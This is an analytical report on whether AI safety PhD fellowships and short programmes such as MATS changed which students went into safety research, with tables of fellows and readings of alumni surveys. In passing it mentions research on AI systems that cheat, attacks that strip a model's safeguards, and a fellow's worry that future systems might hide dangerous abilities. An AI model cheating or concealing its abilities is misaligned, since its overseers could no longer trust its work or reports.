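Each fellow got a stipend of $40,000 a year, tuition and fees, and $10,000 a year for travel, equipment and other research costs, according to Coefficient Giving's *AI Fellowship*. The support lasted through the fifth year of the PhD, and Open Philanthropy could renew it after that. Students in any country could apply, whether they were about to start a PhD or close to finishing one.

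Five full years would have cost $250,000 per fellow before tuition, so the 2018 average of $178,000 suggests that many fellows joined partway through their PhDs. Six of the seven in that class had already started, so they were probably harder to redirect than new students.

Open Philanthropy gave fellows a "broad mandate" to work out which kinds of AI research would be most valuable. Fellows could switch to another topic in AI or machine learning at any point, regardless of the research interests in their applications. They could also keep the funding if they moved to a new research group or university, or pause it during an internship. Open Philanthropy set no rules about where they could intern or who would own the results. It also offered to try to support fellows who wanted to continue their research outside a university.

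The portable funding could help a student leave an adviser uninterested in safety, but the grant announcements do not record whether any fellow moved for this reason.

From 2018 to 2021, Open Philanthropy also said it planned to host gatherings once or twice a year where fellows could learn about each other's work and meet other researchers with similar interests. The 2022 announcement still included fostering a community as an aim but did not mention the gatherings.

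### Betting on strong students

Open Philanthropy thought AI might change civilisation as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. It expected the change to be good on balance but worried about a global catastrophe, and it considered supporting talented young researchers one of the best ways to make a good outcome more likely.

In the last version of the application, students wrote two pages about their research interests, why they had those interests, and how their work related to catastrophic risks from AI. Staff and a few outside machine learning researchers read these statements. A student could propose research that Open Philanthropy considered directly valuable, or could reason carefully about how other work related to the risks. Coefficient Giving says that a student's motives and reasoning can be more informative than their immediate research plans.

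A student with a conventional project could therefore win a fellowship. Catherine Olsson, who worked on Open Philanthropy's technical AI programme, wrote in a comment on the Effective Altruism Forum that the fellows were mostly not early-career AI safety researchers. The 2019 class included Aidan Gomez, who was looking for ways to scale neural networks towards trillions of parameters. The 2020 class included Cody Coleman, who was trying to make state-of-the-art models cheaper to produce, and Dan Hendrycks, who was already working out what safe AI would require.

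Someone replied to Olsson that if fellows were not expected to do safety research, the justification for funding them must be quite different. Open Philanthropy supported committed newcomers separately. In 2018 it recommended about $159,000 in scholarships for two AI researchers, as part of an effort to grow technical AI safety by supporting "value-aligned and qualified early-career researchers". The fellowship was more of a bet on people who might come to care about AI safety, or who might do some good without joining the field.

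That bet meant the fellowship could change more students' plans. If nine of ten fellows already plan to work on safety, the fellowship can bring in at most one more, but if only three do, it can bring in up to seven. An able student who would otherwise have spent a career making models larger or cheaper is also a bigger gain for safety research than one who was going to join it anyway.

But the money itself may have mattered less, because students this strong tend to have other funding. *Open Phil AI Fellowship* (Bergal, 2021), the call for the 2022 class, invited students with existing funding to apply if they found the programme's "mission and community" appealing. Several fellows in earlier classes had other support. Lydia Liu of the 2019 class held a Microsoft fellowship, Clare Lyle of the 2020 class was at Oxford as a Rhodes Scholar, and Chris Maddison of the 2018 class was already a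 research scientist at DeepMind.

For a student with a secure stipend, the award could still pay better, last longer or make it easier to leave an adviser. But any effect on the student's choice of topic would probably have come mostly from the other fellows, the gatherings and the prestige. If so, Open Philanthropy might have achieved much the same for far less than $218,000 per student by inviting students who already had funding to a workshop. The argument for paying them anyway is that a busy student may not take a workshop seriously, whereas five years of support give the student a reason to keep in touch and think hard about what the funder cares about.

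The application may also have influenced students who were rejected. Assuming the 2021 class had five fellows, Open Philanthropy turned down 392 applicants that year. If writing about the long-run effects of AI for the application led 2 percent of them to take up safety research, that would be about eight people, more than the number of fellows. Rejection could also have discouraged some students, and nobody has measured either effect.

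### The 2018 class

The fellows chosen in 2018 have had eight years to change direction. The table's information on Maddison, Gauthier and Janner comes from their own websites. For the others, it comes from Schmidt Sciences' *Fellows Community*, Bosch's *Our People*, Princeton University's *Ruth Fong* and a speaker biography from the Stanford NLP Group (2025). The details for Felix Berkenkamp and Michael Janner date from 2024 and 2025, and either may have moved since.

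| Fellow | Research at the award | Later work | Safety research at the award | Safety research later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aditi Raghunathan | Provably reliable and fair systems, especially under attack | Assistant professor at Carnegie Mellon, robust machine learning | Yes | Yes |
| Felix Berkenkamp | Robots that learn safely in uncertain surroundings | Research scientist at Bosch, safe and efficient learning | Yes | Yes |
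| Ruth Fong | Understanding how neural networks represent information | Lecturer at Princeton, explainable AI | Yes | Yes |
| Chris Maddison | Mathematical tools for large, expressive models | Assistant professor at Toronto, data-efficient learning, AI for medicine and biology | No | No |
| Jon Gauthier | Models of how people acquire and understand language | Postdoc at the University of California, San Francisco, language and the brain | No | No |
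| Michael Janner | Flexible, humanlike problem-solving in machines | OpenAI, language models, reinforcement learning and ChatGPT | No | No |
| Noam Brown | Game theory for strategic reasoning, including poker | OpenAI, multi-step reasoning and multi-agent AI | No | No |

Three of the seven fellows were doing safety research in the broad sense when they won the fellowship, and only those same three were doing it later.

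Those three fellows already had a clear direction. Fong told the University of Oxford at the time that interpretability was needed to understand cases where AI fails (*DPhil student Ruth Fong selected as AI Fellow*). She now researches how to understand trained models and also teaches introductory courses, so counting her as one safety researcher shows little about how much time she has for research.

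Raghunathan's work has moved closer to the safety of advanced AI. Schmidt Sciences' *Community Perspective* lists her project on reliable machine learning under AI safety and security, and ML Anthology's *Raghunathan, Aditi* includes the 2025 paper *Reasoning as an Adaptive Defense for Safety*. But Open Philanthropy also supported her research with later grants. After one in August 2021, it recommended $343,235 over three years for her work at Carnegie Mellon on inputs designed to make models fail. She also held a Google PhD fellowship. If the later grants kept her on the subject, a before-and-after count would overstate the effect of the Open Philanthropy fellowship.

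Two fellows went into general AI development. Before winning the fellowship, Brown had built Libratus, the first AI to beat top professionals at no-limit poker. At OpenAI he has worked on reasoning models, which do more computation before they answer. In his Stanford lecture *RL for LLMs*, Brown (2026) introduced these models with the story of his early poker programs, which suggests a fairly continuous line of research from before the fellowship to the present.

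Janner was the only member of the class who had not yet started a PhD, so he should have had the most freedom to choose a new subject. In his own account of his work at OpenAI, he mentions language models, reinforcement learning and ChatGPT, but nothing specifically about safety. OpenAI also employs safety researchers, so knowing someone's employer isn't enough to tell whether they work on safety.

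Neither fellow broke the terms of the award. Open Philanthropy asked fellows to act in the way they thought most likely to improve outcomes from AI, and a fellow could sincerely conclude that this meant building better models. Someone who thinks general AI development increases the danger would consider the same career harmful.

Gauthier's case is harder to classify. When he won, he wrote that the fellowship would support "more interpretable, robust systems for language understanding" and discussion of AI's risks. He later co-wrote a paper on a robustness question, whether language models' judgements of grammar stay consistent in different contexts, but his career has stayed in the science of human language.

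Maddison says his interests are data-efficient learning and AI for medicine and biology, but ML Anthology's *Maddison, Chris J* lists a 2025 workshop paper on language model agents that fail to act on what they know about risks. If one paper of this kind were enough to count someone, the later total would rise from three to four.

Maddison may also have affected safety research through his students. He and David Duvenaud supervised Dami Choi, who joined the fellowship in 2020 while working on ways to make neural network training faster, more reliable and more interpretable. Maddison now lists Choi and another former PhD student as staff at Transluce, a nonprofit laboratory that studies how AI models behave and why. Choi's path looks like the kind Open Philanthropy hoped for. But she had two supervisors, a fellowship of her own and some interest in interpretability from the start, so it's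 impossible to tell which of these mattered.

The count of three fellows in safety also depends on a generous definition. Open Philanthropy's sample topics included reliability, interpretability and reward learning, which means training a system to pursue what people want. It warned that not all work on these topics would be relevant to alignment. A count limited to work on risks from highly capable AI might have included none of the seven fellows at the time of the award, and perhaps only Raghunathan later.

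### What the 2018 count can show

As with any before-and-after count, the unchanged total does not rule out an effect. The award may have kept some of the three in safety, or the fellows may have moved into the field less often than similar applicants did as interest in it grew.

None of the four fellows who began outside safety research was mainly working on it later, so the award produced no lasting converts in this class. If the award added safety researchers, it must have done so by keeping people in the field or by influencing others, such as students and colleagues. A fellow could also have worked on safety for a few years between the two dates compared, which the count would miss.

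Seven people are too few to judge the whole programme by. If one more of them had switched to safety research, the share working in safety would have been 14 percentage points higher. Open Philanthropy also chose rather different students in later years.

### The 2022 class

By 2022 most of the fellows were already working on safety. The table is based on the profiles Open Philanthropy published when it announced the class. The last column shows which fellowships Open Philanthropy shared with the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology.

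| Fellow | Research at the award | Safety research | Shared funding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adam Gleave | Robust reinforcement learning and learning human values | Yes | No |
| Cassidy Laidlaw | Scalable methods for aligning AI with human values | Yes | No |
| Lauro Langosco | Alignment, and how deep learning systems generalise | Yes | No |
| Maksym Andriushchenko | Robustness to hostile inputs and unfamiliar data | Yes | No |
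| Cynthia Chen | AI that follows human preferences when mistakes are costly | Yes | Yes |
| Erik Jenner | Alignment methods that could work for very powerful AI | Yes | Yes |
| Johannes Treutlein | Keeping AI safe and reliable as it becomes more capable | Yes | Yes |
| Usman Anwar | What makes human-aligned AI hard to build | Yes | Yes |
| Zhijing Jin | Robust, explainable language models aligned with human values | Yes | Yes |
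| Qian Huang | Bringing machine reasoning closer to human reasoning | Partly | No |
| Daniel Kunin | Theory of how neural networks learn | No | No |

Nine of the 11 fellows were clearly doing safety research. Huang, who was interested in interpretability among other things, could be counted as a tenth. Kunin's work had possible uses in robustness but was mainly theoretical. Some fellows had been in the field for a while. Gleave was in the fifth year of a PhD. Chen, Jenner and Langosco had each spent time at the Center for Human-Compatible AI, an alignment research centre at Berkeley, so their interest in the subject predated Open Philanthropy's award.

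The share of profiles describing work on aligning AI with human values or preferences, or on learning what those are, rose with each class. It was none of seven in 2018, one of eight in 2019, two of ten in 2020, two of five in 2021 and at least seven of 11 in 2022. Olsson's remark about fellows who were mostly not safety researchers fits the earlier classes much better than the later ones.

The programme's stated aim also became narrower. According to UCSB GradPost's *The Open Phil AI Fellowship Now Accepting Applications* (2020), the fellowship was open to students "interested in any research topic within AI" who wanted to improve the outcome of transformative AI. The last version of the programme's terms specifies research that makes a global catastrophe from advanced AI less likely. Without a breakdown of applicants by topic, outsiders can't tell whether Open Philanthropy became stricter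 or more alignment students applied as the field grew.

The fellowship could turn at most two members of its 2022 class, Huang and Kunin, into full-time safety researchers. Its main possible benefit was helping fellows stay in the field, work on harder problems or finish with fewer distractions. Andriushchenko has stayed in the field. He co-wrote an April 2026 article about AI systems that cheat, which the ELLIS Institute Tübingen, a German AI research institute, lists under AI safety and alignment.

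It is too early to include some of the others in a count of the class's careers. A student who started a PhD in autumn 2022 finishes the fifth year in 2027, and Laidlaw delayed starting the fellowship until 2023. Even if all nine are still in safety in 2027, their settled interests could explain that as well as the award could.

### Sharing fellows with another funder

Five of the 11 had also won fellowships from the Future of Life Institute, which reserves its PhD awards for research on AI existential safety. Open Philanthropy and the institute each paid half the cost of those five fellowships. If the $1.84 million that Open Philanthropy reported covers only its own share, it paid for the equivalent of 8.5 full fellowships at about $216,000 each. That is close to the programme's average and would explain why the 2022 class looks so cheap.

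The shared awards are the clearest case in which Open Philanthropy's money may not have changed anything for the students who received it. A second funder had already chosen them for safety research and might have paid the full cost if Open Philanthropy had turned them down. The money could still have helped others, because five half-fellowships would have saved the institute enough to fund two or three more students, if it had good applicants waiting and chose to spend the savings that way.

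Both funders can reasonably include the five fellows in their own totals. But adding the totals across safety programmes would count these fellows twice, and giving each funder full credit for their later careers would exaggerate the effect of the funding.

### The end of the programme

The 2022 class was the last. Coefficient Giving describes the fellowship as "on pause until further notice" and gives no reason. It does not appear to have published an evaluation of the program, although it has run broader surveys of what led people into this kind of work.

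Open Philanthropy could evaluate the fellowship using its application records. More than 1,100 students applied for the first four classes, and their research statements could show how interested they were in safety before it chose the fellows. Staff could compare fellows with the finalists who came closest to winning and see where both groups are now.

Comparing fellows with finalists would give only a rough estimate, because there were so few fellows. With 41 people in each group, and about half of each now in safety research, the 95 percent confidence interval would extend about 22 percentage points either side of the estimated difference. The comparison could detect a very large effect but would probably miss one of five or ten percentage points.

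## PhD fellowships reserved for safety topics

The Future of Life Institute, which shared five fellows with Open Philanthropy in 2022, gives its fellows far less choice of subject. Its Vitalik Buterin PhD Fellowship, named after the co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum who funded it, supports only research on AI existential safety. The institute defines this as work that could help prevent AI from causing human extinction or otherwise permanently ruining humanity's prospects.

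### What the Buterin fellowship offers

According to the Future of Life Institute's *Technical PhD Fellowships*, its fellows get tuition and fees for five years, a $40,000 annual stipend at universities in the United States, Britain and Canada, and $10,000 a year for expenses such as travel and computing. That comes to $250,000 over five years before tuition, the same as an Open Philanthropy fellowship.

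The fellowship stipend may not raise a student's pay. In *AI Existential Safety PhD Fellowship 2026*, Oregon State University advertised the latest round as covering the normal stipend of the student's own programme, up to $40,000. A student whose department pays $35,000 would therefore earn no more by taking the fellowship. The attraction would be the research money and the freedom to work on safety.

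The institute's definition of its subject leaves out much of what other funders call safety research. Work on preventing collisions between driverless cars, reducing racial bias in predictions of reoffending, or making AI systems more capable in general counts only if it is part of a coherent plan to apply it to existential risk.

### Eligibility as a test of need

Students about to start a PhD only have to plan to work on existential safety. The institute also accepts current PhD students if they "would not otherwise have funding" for this research. This second rule is meant to establish, before the institute makes an award, whether the student would do the research without it. A student whose adviser has a grant for alignment research should not qualify, but a student on a computer vision grant should, because that money cannot pay for safety research.

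Suppose 100 existing students want the fellowship, and 15 of them would work on safety only if they won it. If the institute chose at random, 15 percent of its awards would change what someone worked on. If the rule excludes 40 students who already have money for safety research, the share rises to 15 out of 60, or 25 percent. The other 45 eligible students would do the research anyway.

Students without funding for safety research may still be able to do it. A statistics student who lives on teaching pay can write a safety thesis. Another student may be waiting to hear about a university fellowship, or have an adviser who would find the money if the application failed. The adviser has little reason to mention this, since a fellowship frees that money for someone else. Reviewers would find it hard to tell these students from those who need the award to work on safety.

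New students do not face the same need rule. It probably applied to only half of the first class, because four of the eight fellows were about to start their PhDs, according to the institute's profiles *Erik Jenner*, *Xin Cynthia Chen*, *Johannes Treutlein* and *Alexander Pan*. Luke Bailey, who joined in 2024, also had a Stanford Graduate Fellowship in his first year, according to his website, *Luke Bailey*. The rules allow new students to hold both. The two awards may have covered different costs or years, so he may still have needed the Buterin money.

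A practical reason to treat new students differently is that they apply in the autumn, before universities have told them whether they have a place or what it would pay. Professors may also find it easier to accept an applicant who brings five years of funding. The institute refunds shortlisted applicants' application fees for up to five PhD programmes, so it can influence where they apply as well as what they study.

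### What fellows had done before

Almost 100 people applied in the first round of the Future of Life Institute's PhD and postdoctoral fellowships, and a panel of 25 academics chose eight PhD students and one postdoc (Jones, 2022, *FLI July 2022 Newsletter*). The institute now lists 17 PhD fellows, with only two in each class from 2023 to 2025 and three in 2026. An earlier version of its list put one of the 2026 fellows, Yawen Duan, in the 2023 class.

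Of the five fellows shared with Open Philanthropy, all but Zhijing Jin had clearly been working on alignment or a closely related problem. The table covers the other 12 and is based on the institute's profiles *Stephen Casper*, *Erik Jones*, *Caspar Oesterheld*, *Kayo Yin*, *Luke Bailey*, *Angira Sharma*, *Samyak Jain*, *Jared Moore* and *Yawen Duan*, and on the websites of Pan and Zhang (*Joie Zhang*). The entry for Lisa Thiergart comes from *Lisa Thiergart*, published by MATS, a short research fellowship that pairs people with mentors in safety research.

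| Fellow | Class | Earlier work | Clear safety work before the award |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stephen Casper | 2022 | AI safety as an undergraduate, and time at the Center for Human-Compatible AI | Yes |
| Erik Jones | 2022 | Robustness, as a PhD student | Yes |
| Alexander Pan | 2022 | A paper on what goes wrong when an AI system has a badly specified goal | Yes |
| Caspar Oesterheld | 2023 | Safe dealings between AI agents with conflicting aims | Yes |
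| Kayo Yin | 2023 | Language technology | Unclear |
| Luke Bailey | 2024 | Research at the Center for Human-Compatible AI | Yes |
| Angira Sharma | 2024 | Legal text, supply chains and image analysis | Unclear |
| Samyak Jain | 2025 | Internship at a Cambridge AI safety laboratory | Yes |
| Jared Moore | 2025 | University teaching and posts at AI organisations | Unclear |
| Yawen Duan | 2026 | AI safety research manager at Concordia AI | Yes |
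| Lisa Thiergart | 2026 | Research lead at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an alignment nonprofit | Yes |
| Joie Zhang | 2026 | Alignment research at MATS as an undergraduate | Yes |

Including the shared fellows, at least 13 of the 17 were already working on safety. The fellowship could therefore have brought at most four people into the field, though it may have helped others stay.

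Fellows may have written their profiles after winning, for a funder that wanted to hear about existential safety, so the profiles can make their interest look older or firmer than it was. The evidence for Casper is stronger because The Harvard Crimson's *Stephen M. Casper* (2020) described him as studying machine learning for AI safety well before the Buterin fellowship existed. The dates are least certain for Oesterheld, whose profile describes his PhD work but doesn't give a start date. The four unclear cases may also include people whose profiles omit earlier safety work.

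### Why committed students might still need funding

Requiring fellows to work on safety gives a funder some assurance that its money will pay for safety research, which Open Philanthropy's open mandate did not provide. Fellowships with this requirement also appeal most to people who have already chosen the subject, as the NIH's targeted calls probably did.

Supporters of these fellowships can reply that a student who wants to work on safety also needs an adviser's consent, free time and access to computers. Casper told the Crimson that if he didn't get into graduate school, he would spend a few years as a machine learning engineer. He got in, and is now an assistant professor of public policy, according to Harvard Kennedy School's *Stephen Casper*. A committed student who wasn't admitted could easily have taken the engineering job instead, at least for a while.

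Getting an adviser's consent was probably not the main obstacle for the first class of fellows, since six of the eight had advisers with an established interest in alignment or robustness, including Stuart Russell at Berkeley and David Krueger at Cambridge. Consent could matter much more for a student in an ordinary computer vision laboratory. The Future of Life Institute requires mentors of applicants to its postdoctoral fellowship to promise in writing to support the applicant's safety research, according to Harvard FAS's *Future of Life Institute*.

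A shortage of computing is easier to document. When Krueger was setting up his research group, it had fewer than two graphics processors per member and none of the latest models, according to ARM Fund's *David Krueger*, a note on a $200,000 computing grant from February 2021. Usman Anwar, one of Krueger's students, later won a Buterin fellowship. The grant equals 20 years of one fellow's research allowance, so a funder worried about computing might do more by supporting the laboratory directly.

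The strongest argument for funding students already committed to safety research may be that it saves their advisers money. An adviser in an alignment group will probably spend the savings on another alignment student, so ten awards to people who would have done safety research anyway could still add several safety researchers. But the awards would add nobody if the advisers had no suitable applicants, or if the extra students would otherwise have joined other safety groups.

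Mentorship may help some committed students more than a stipend does. Treutlein, who held both the Buterin and Open Philanthropy fellowships, has also credited MATS with getting him "deeper into AI safety research". In *Johannes Treutlein*, a testimonial published by MATS, he says the program matched him with the alignment researcher Evan Hubinger, whose projects would otherwise have been harder to join. Because he was writing a testimonial for MATS, his account doesn't show that the two fellowships mattered less.

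### Smaller and shorter awards

The Cooperative AI Foundation funds research on how AI systems can work with each other and with people without conflict or harmful collusion. Its PhD fellowship began in 2025. For 2026, the foundation received 240 applications, 35 percent more than in the first year, and chose 14 fellows, according to its *Announcing the 2026 Cooperative AI PhD Fellows*.

In December 2023, OpenAI announced a one-year fellowship for graduate students as part of its Superalignment grants, a programme for research on controlling AI systems more capable than people. Applicants did not need experience in alignment.

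| | Buterin | Cooperative AI | OpenAI Superalignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Living costs | Up to $40,000 a year | Up to $40,000 a year, for the top group only | $75,000 |
| Research costs | $10,000 a year | Budgets for computing and conferences | $75,000, including computing |
| Length of stipend | Five years | Up to three years | One year |
| Students it was meant for | Those planning existential safety research | Those with a specific interest in cooperative AI | Those wanting to work on alignment, including newcomers |

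Most Cooperative AI fellows do not receive a salary from the foundation. It pays living costs only for "Scholars", who ranked in the top 1 percent of applicants, which would be two or three people in 2026. Other fellows need another way to pay for their PhDs. Annie Ulichney, for example, has an NSF fellowship. For students like her, the foundation's support could pay for larger experiments or introduce them to collaborators, but it is unlikely to affect whether they can do a PhD.

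The foundation requires applicants to have a "specific interest in cooperative AI" and also judges how clearly they have committed themselves to the subject. At least three of the 2026 fellows had been through MATS. One of them, Aashiq Muhamed, has also written about the danger of human extinction for the website of another funder, the Future of Life Institute, on a page titled *Aashiq Muhamed*.

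Even so, the class is more mixed than the Buterin fellows. About half of the 14 profiles describe research directly about safety, such as detecting collusion between AI agents. The others mostly describe related subjects, including group deliberation, game theory and how social norms develop. The foundation's events and researchers might lead someone who studies social norms in people to apply that work to AI agents. The foundation may therefore be more likely than the institute to change a fellow's direction, even though it spends much less on most fellows.

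OpenAI's Superalignment grant did the most to invite newcomers, and recipients could spend half the money on computing and other research costs. But a student who used it to leave an adviser's project would have needed new funding after a year. The grant also attracted people already in the field. Princeton CITP's *Xiangyu Qi* describes a PhD student who held both the grant and a Princeton fellowship and studied weaknesses in the safety and security of AI systems, though one case doesn't show how many other recipients were new to the subject.

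### Relabelling

A topic rule also gives students a reason to describe their existing work as safety research. The Future of Life Institute's definition makes this fairly easy, because the same experiment can qualify or fail depending on the research plan it belongs to. For example, interpretability research counts to the extent that it helps people judge whether a system could behave catastrophically in new situations. A student who already works on interpretability could add a page about this to the proposal without changing the experiments.

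The institute has good reason to ask about the plan, since two students can use the same method for very different purposes. But reviewers see only the proposal, and a student may lose interest in the plan after receiving the money. Nobody appears to have measured how often this happens in AI safety fellowships.

Zhijing Jin's career shows how hard it can be to tell relabelled research from a real change in research. In 2022 Jin was using causal inference, a set of methods for separating causes from correlations, to make language models more robust and easier to explain. The Future of Life Institute's *Zhijing Jin* linked this work to "inner alignment", which concerns whether a trained system pursues the goal its training was meant to give it. Her research was relevant to safety in the broad sense, but the summary of her project mentioned only language technology for social good and its connection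 with causality.

Jin is now an assistant professor at the University of Toronto. A later version of the Future of Life Institute's profile describes her concern about misaligned superintelligence and lists papers on attacks that remove a model's safeguards. This looks like a move towards safety, and she is the member of the first class whose direction the fellowship most likely changed. But Open Philanthropy's fellowship, which she had also won, and the rapid growth of safety research over the same years could also explain the move. The institute's list of safety papers from her laboratory also includes work on political bias and content moderation, which only some definitions of safety would cover.

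Samyak Jain studies how neural networks learn and why they generalise well, which a student could easily pursue without mentioning safety. His Future of Life Institute profile, *Samyak Jain*, presents this work as necessary for building systems that share human values. He had expressed the same kind of concern while working at Microsoft Research, apparently before the award, which suggests that he wasn't just relabelling his research. In an earlier version of the profile, he worried that future systems might hide dangerous abilities.

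Relabelling a project does not itself benefit the funder, but it can lead to changes in the research. A student who has to explain how a project bears on existential risk may think of a better experiment, and the fellowship's events may introduce the student to people who want to see it done.

A funder could check whether fellows changed their research or only how they described it by having independent researchers rate how directly their papers from before and after the award addressed a safety problem. The raters would see only the methods and results, without dates, introductions or acknowledgements. If the ratings were no higher after the award, fellows had probably changed their descriptions more than their research. The funder would also need ratings of unsuccessful applicants' papers, because safety has become a more common subject throughout machine learning.

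### Jobs at AI companies

The Future of Life Institute now tries to influence fellows' careers as well as their topics. New fellows must agree to give half their gross pay to charity if they join certain AI companies within two years of finishing the fellowship. The condition covers companies that are racing to build AI at or beyond human level and are not pushing for strong, binding regulation. The institute names Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and xAI. It considers joining these companies harmful on balance, even on a safety team, and applies the same condition to postdocs, according to its *Technical Postdoctoral Fellowships*.

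A fellow who earned a $400,000 salary at one of these companies would have to give away $200,000 a year, and the agreement also covers bonuses and stock. This gives fellows a strong reason to choose a university or nonprofit, but it also gives people who hope to join a company's alignment team a strong reason not to apply. If few future fellows go to these companies, the condition may have changed their plans or attracted people who never wanted such jobs.

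The condition also makes it harder to compare programmes. A fellow who joins Anthropic to work on alignment is still a safety researcher by most counts, but the institute would regard the move as a loss. The institute's 2022 announcement of Casper and Jin's class did not mention the condition, so their academic careers should not be credited to it.

### The 2026 pause

The Future of Life Institute did not accept fellowship applications in autumn 2026. It is "taking a pause to reflect on the program and reassess its direction", according to its *Fellowships* page. The pause also covers its postdoctoral awards and its PhD fellowships in US-China AI governance. The institute praises what fellows have achieved but has given no reason for the pause and no date for reopening. With Open Philanthropy's fellowship also on pause, students have lost two programmes that would have paid for most or all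 of a PhD.

The institute publishes a list of fellows' papers, but its application files would be more useful for judging the fellowship's effect, as with Open Philanthropy. The first round alone had about 90 unsuccessful applicants.

Researchers could also use the pause to study whether the fellowships are needed. A typical year has only two or three fellows, too few for their absence to be noticeable in the total number of safety PhDs. Researchers could instead ask alignment groups which students they wanted to admit for 2027 but could not afford, then track what those students did instead.

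## Short research fellowships and the missing comparison groups

Students can also try safety research through a short research fellowship, without committing a PhD to it. Many participants are partway through a degree or have just finished one. These programmes admit far more people than the Buterin and Open Philanthropy fellowships did, so they could have a larger effect on the field. Their organisers have published more about what participants do afterwards, but very little about what similar people do without the programme.

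### How MATS works

More than 500 people have completed MATS, which brings most of its fellows to Berkeley or London to work with an established safety researcher. For summer 2026, MATS offered a 12-week fellowship with a $15,000 stipend, $12,000 for computing, and housing, meals and travel. The stipend is equivalent to $65,000 a year, more than the $40,000 a Buterin fellow can receive. About three-quarters of fellows continue into a funded extension of 6 to 12 months. MATS added an autumn programme in 2026 and now runs three programmes a year.

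MATS chooses mentors, who then choose fellows for their own projects. Rocket, Vaughan and colleagues, who include MATS staff, write in *MATS Winter 2023-24 Retrospective* that mentors are the best judges of who can contribute to their research. That winter 429 people applied and 15 percent got in, but individual mentors accepted from 2.6 to 33 percent of their applicants. For summer 2026, MATS screened about 2,200 applicants centrally before mentors ranked those who remained, and it made about 120 offers (MATS, 2026).

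A MATS fellow has less choice of topic than most PhD fellows. The fellow joins a mentor's line of research, whereas an NSF fellow can take the money to any willing adviser. This makes the programme closer to an assistantship under a safety researcher. That may be an advantage, since biomedical students on assistantships were more likely to go into research than those on fellowships.

The choice of mentors can also affect the field's agenda. Rocket and colleagues estimated that the field had about 500 technical researchers when MATS was taking about 60 people per programme. Interpretability featured in 52 percent of the final presentations in winter 2023-24, so a student who arrived with a general interest in safety had a good chance of leaving with experience in interpretability. MATS planned to make interpretability less dominant in later programmes.

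Fellows usually know something about safety before they arrive. The organisers told applicants for the winter programme that the ideal candidate wanted a career reducing catastrophic risk from AI and already knew as much about safety as someone who had completed an introductory alignment course. In the summer 2026 application, described in MATS's *B3 — Do AI-safety engagement signals predict ranking?*, people ranked AI risks and were scored on how closely their order matched a reference list. They also reported which safety courses and programmes they had joined and how long they had been involved. Any later count of fellows working in safety will therefore partly reflect the selection of people who were already interested in it.

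### What MATS fellows say they would have done

At the start of the winter 2023-24 programme, organisers asked fellows what they would most likely be doing that winter if MATS did not exist. Twenty-four percent said they would be doing alignment research alone, and 13 percent said they would be doing it with a mentor. Twenty-one percent said they would be working at a technology company outside alignment, and 13 percent said they would be taking classes.

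Assuming nobody chose both research answers, 37 percent of fellows expected to be doing alignment research that winter even without the fellowship. They answered before they had much experience of the programme, so they had less reason than alumni to credit it. However, the question covered only one winter, so the answers don't show whether fellows would have gone into safety research in the long run. Someone who would have been taking classes might have been preparing for a safety PhD, and someone who would have been working alone might have given up by spring.

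Almost half of that cohort were studying for a degree, so the programme also interrupts or redirects some PhDs. In the 2024 alumni analysis by MATS, one former fellow had returned to a PhD at Imperial and was trying to turn an idea from MATS into a thesis project. Another planned to pause a PhD to join Anthropic. A third had slightly damaged their relationship with their supervisor by leaving to do unrelated work. The Imperial example is the closest to what a safety funder would want from a short programme for PhD students, because a few months with a mentor may have changed the topic of research that someone else was funding.

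### The 2024 and 2025 alumni surveys

The 2024 analysis covers the first four MATS programmes, which ran from winter 2021-22 to summer 2023. Seventy-two alumni replied, a response rate of 46 percent. Of these, 78 percent were working on alignment, with 49 percent in a job or internship and 29 percent doing independent research. Only one respondent counted in the figures was working on AI capabilities.

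With this response rate, the true share could be anywhere from 36 to 90 percent. Of about 157 alumni, 56 replied and were working on alignment. The share would be 36 percent if none of the alumni who didn't reply were working on it, and 90 percent if all of them were. Alumni who had left the field probably had less reason to answer, so the true share is likely to be below 78 percent. At least a third of early fellows were still in the field, but we can't tell from the survey how many would have been there without MATS.

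The 29 percent doing independent research are also harder to interpret than those with jobs. Some may have been building a career in safety, while others may have been looking for work or living on a grant that was about to end. One respondent who had applied for safety jobs for years found short-term grants too stressful and had begun to doubt that continuing would do much good.

The survey did ask whether alumni would have published without MATS, and 78 percent said that their publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened. This figure must exclude people who hadn't published, since only 68 percent of respondents had published any alignment research. It also combines two very different answers, because "possibly" expresses much less confidence in the program's effect than "probably" does. The most common publication was a post on LessWrong, an online forum where people often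 discuss AI safety, so many of these publications were less substantial than a conference paper.

Thirty percent of alumni said they would have taken part without a stipend. In an earlier survey reported by Rocket and colleagues, the share was 35 percent, and the average alumnus would have accepted $2,160 a month, less than half of the $4,800 that MATS later offered. These answers suggest that the stipend did not persuade many people to take up safety. They are less informative about the rest of the programme, because someone might attend unpaid to get mentorship that was unavailable elsewhere. The surveys also missed people who stayed away because the stipend was too low, and alumni answered after seeing how valuable the programme was.

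Based on the results, MATS cut the stipend from $40 to $30 an hour, which paid for about 18 more places. If most fellows would accept a lower stipend, a funder gains more by adding places than by raising stipends, as long as there are enough good mentors.

In 2025, 123 alumni answered another MATS survey, which asked how the programme had helped them.

| How MATS helped | Respondents |
|---|---|
| Better research or technical skills | 32 |
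| A stronger résumé | 30 |
| Professional connections | 24 |
| A reference from a mentor | 21 |
| Individual support from MATS staff | 13 |
| Other | 6 |

These answers matter for displacement because a stronger résumé or a good reference may only help a fellow get a post over another candidate, while better skills can let the fellow do research that otherwise might not have happened. Alumni named a résumé, connections or a reference 75 times in all and skills 32 times, although one person could give several answers. References may still benefit research if they help employers find better researchers.

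MATS warns that engaged and successful alumni were more likely to take part in this survey, and treats the results as an upper bound on its effect. Recent fellows also had less time to produce work. A third of respondents from the latest cohort had published since MATS, compared with three-quarters of those from a cohort about six months earlier.

In its recruitment, MATS most often cites the figure that 80 percent of alumni work directly in AI safety or security. Its call for summer 2026 applied this to alumni in general, but a later notice limits it to people who finished before 2025. The narrower claim is more useful because many recent fellows are still in the extension. But it still covers only fellows, so it can't separate the effect of training from the effect of selection.

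### Counting additional people at AI Safety Camp

AI Safety Camp puts people interested in safety into small teams that work part-time on a research project for a few weeks. Its organisers paid Arb Research, a consultancy, $10,000 to assess how many new researchers the camp had produced. Holton and Yagudin published the results in January 2024. Yagudin and Arb's other director had both attended the camp. Holton led the investigation independently, but the directors and the camp's organisers could comment before publication.

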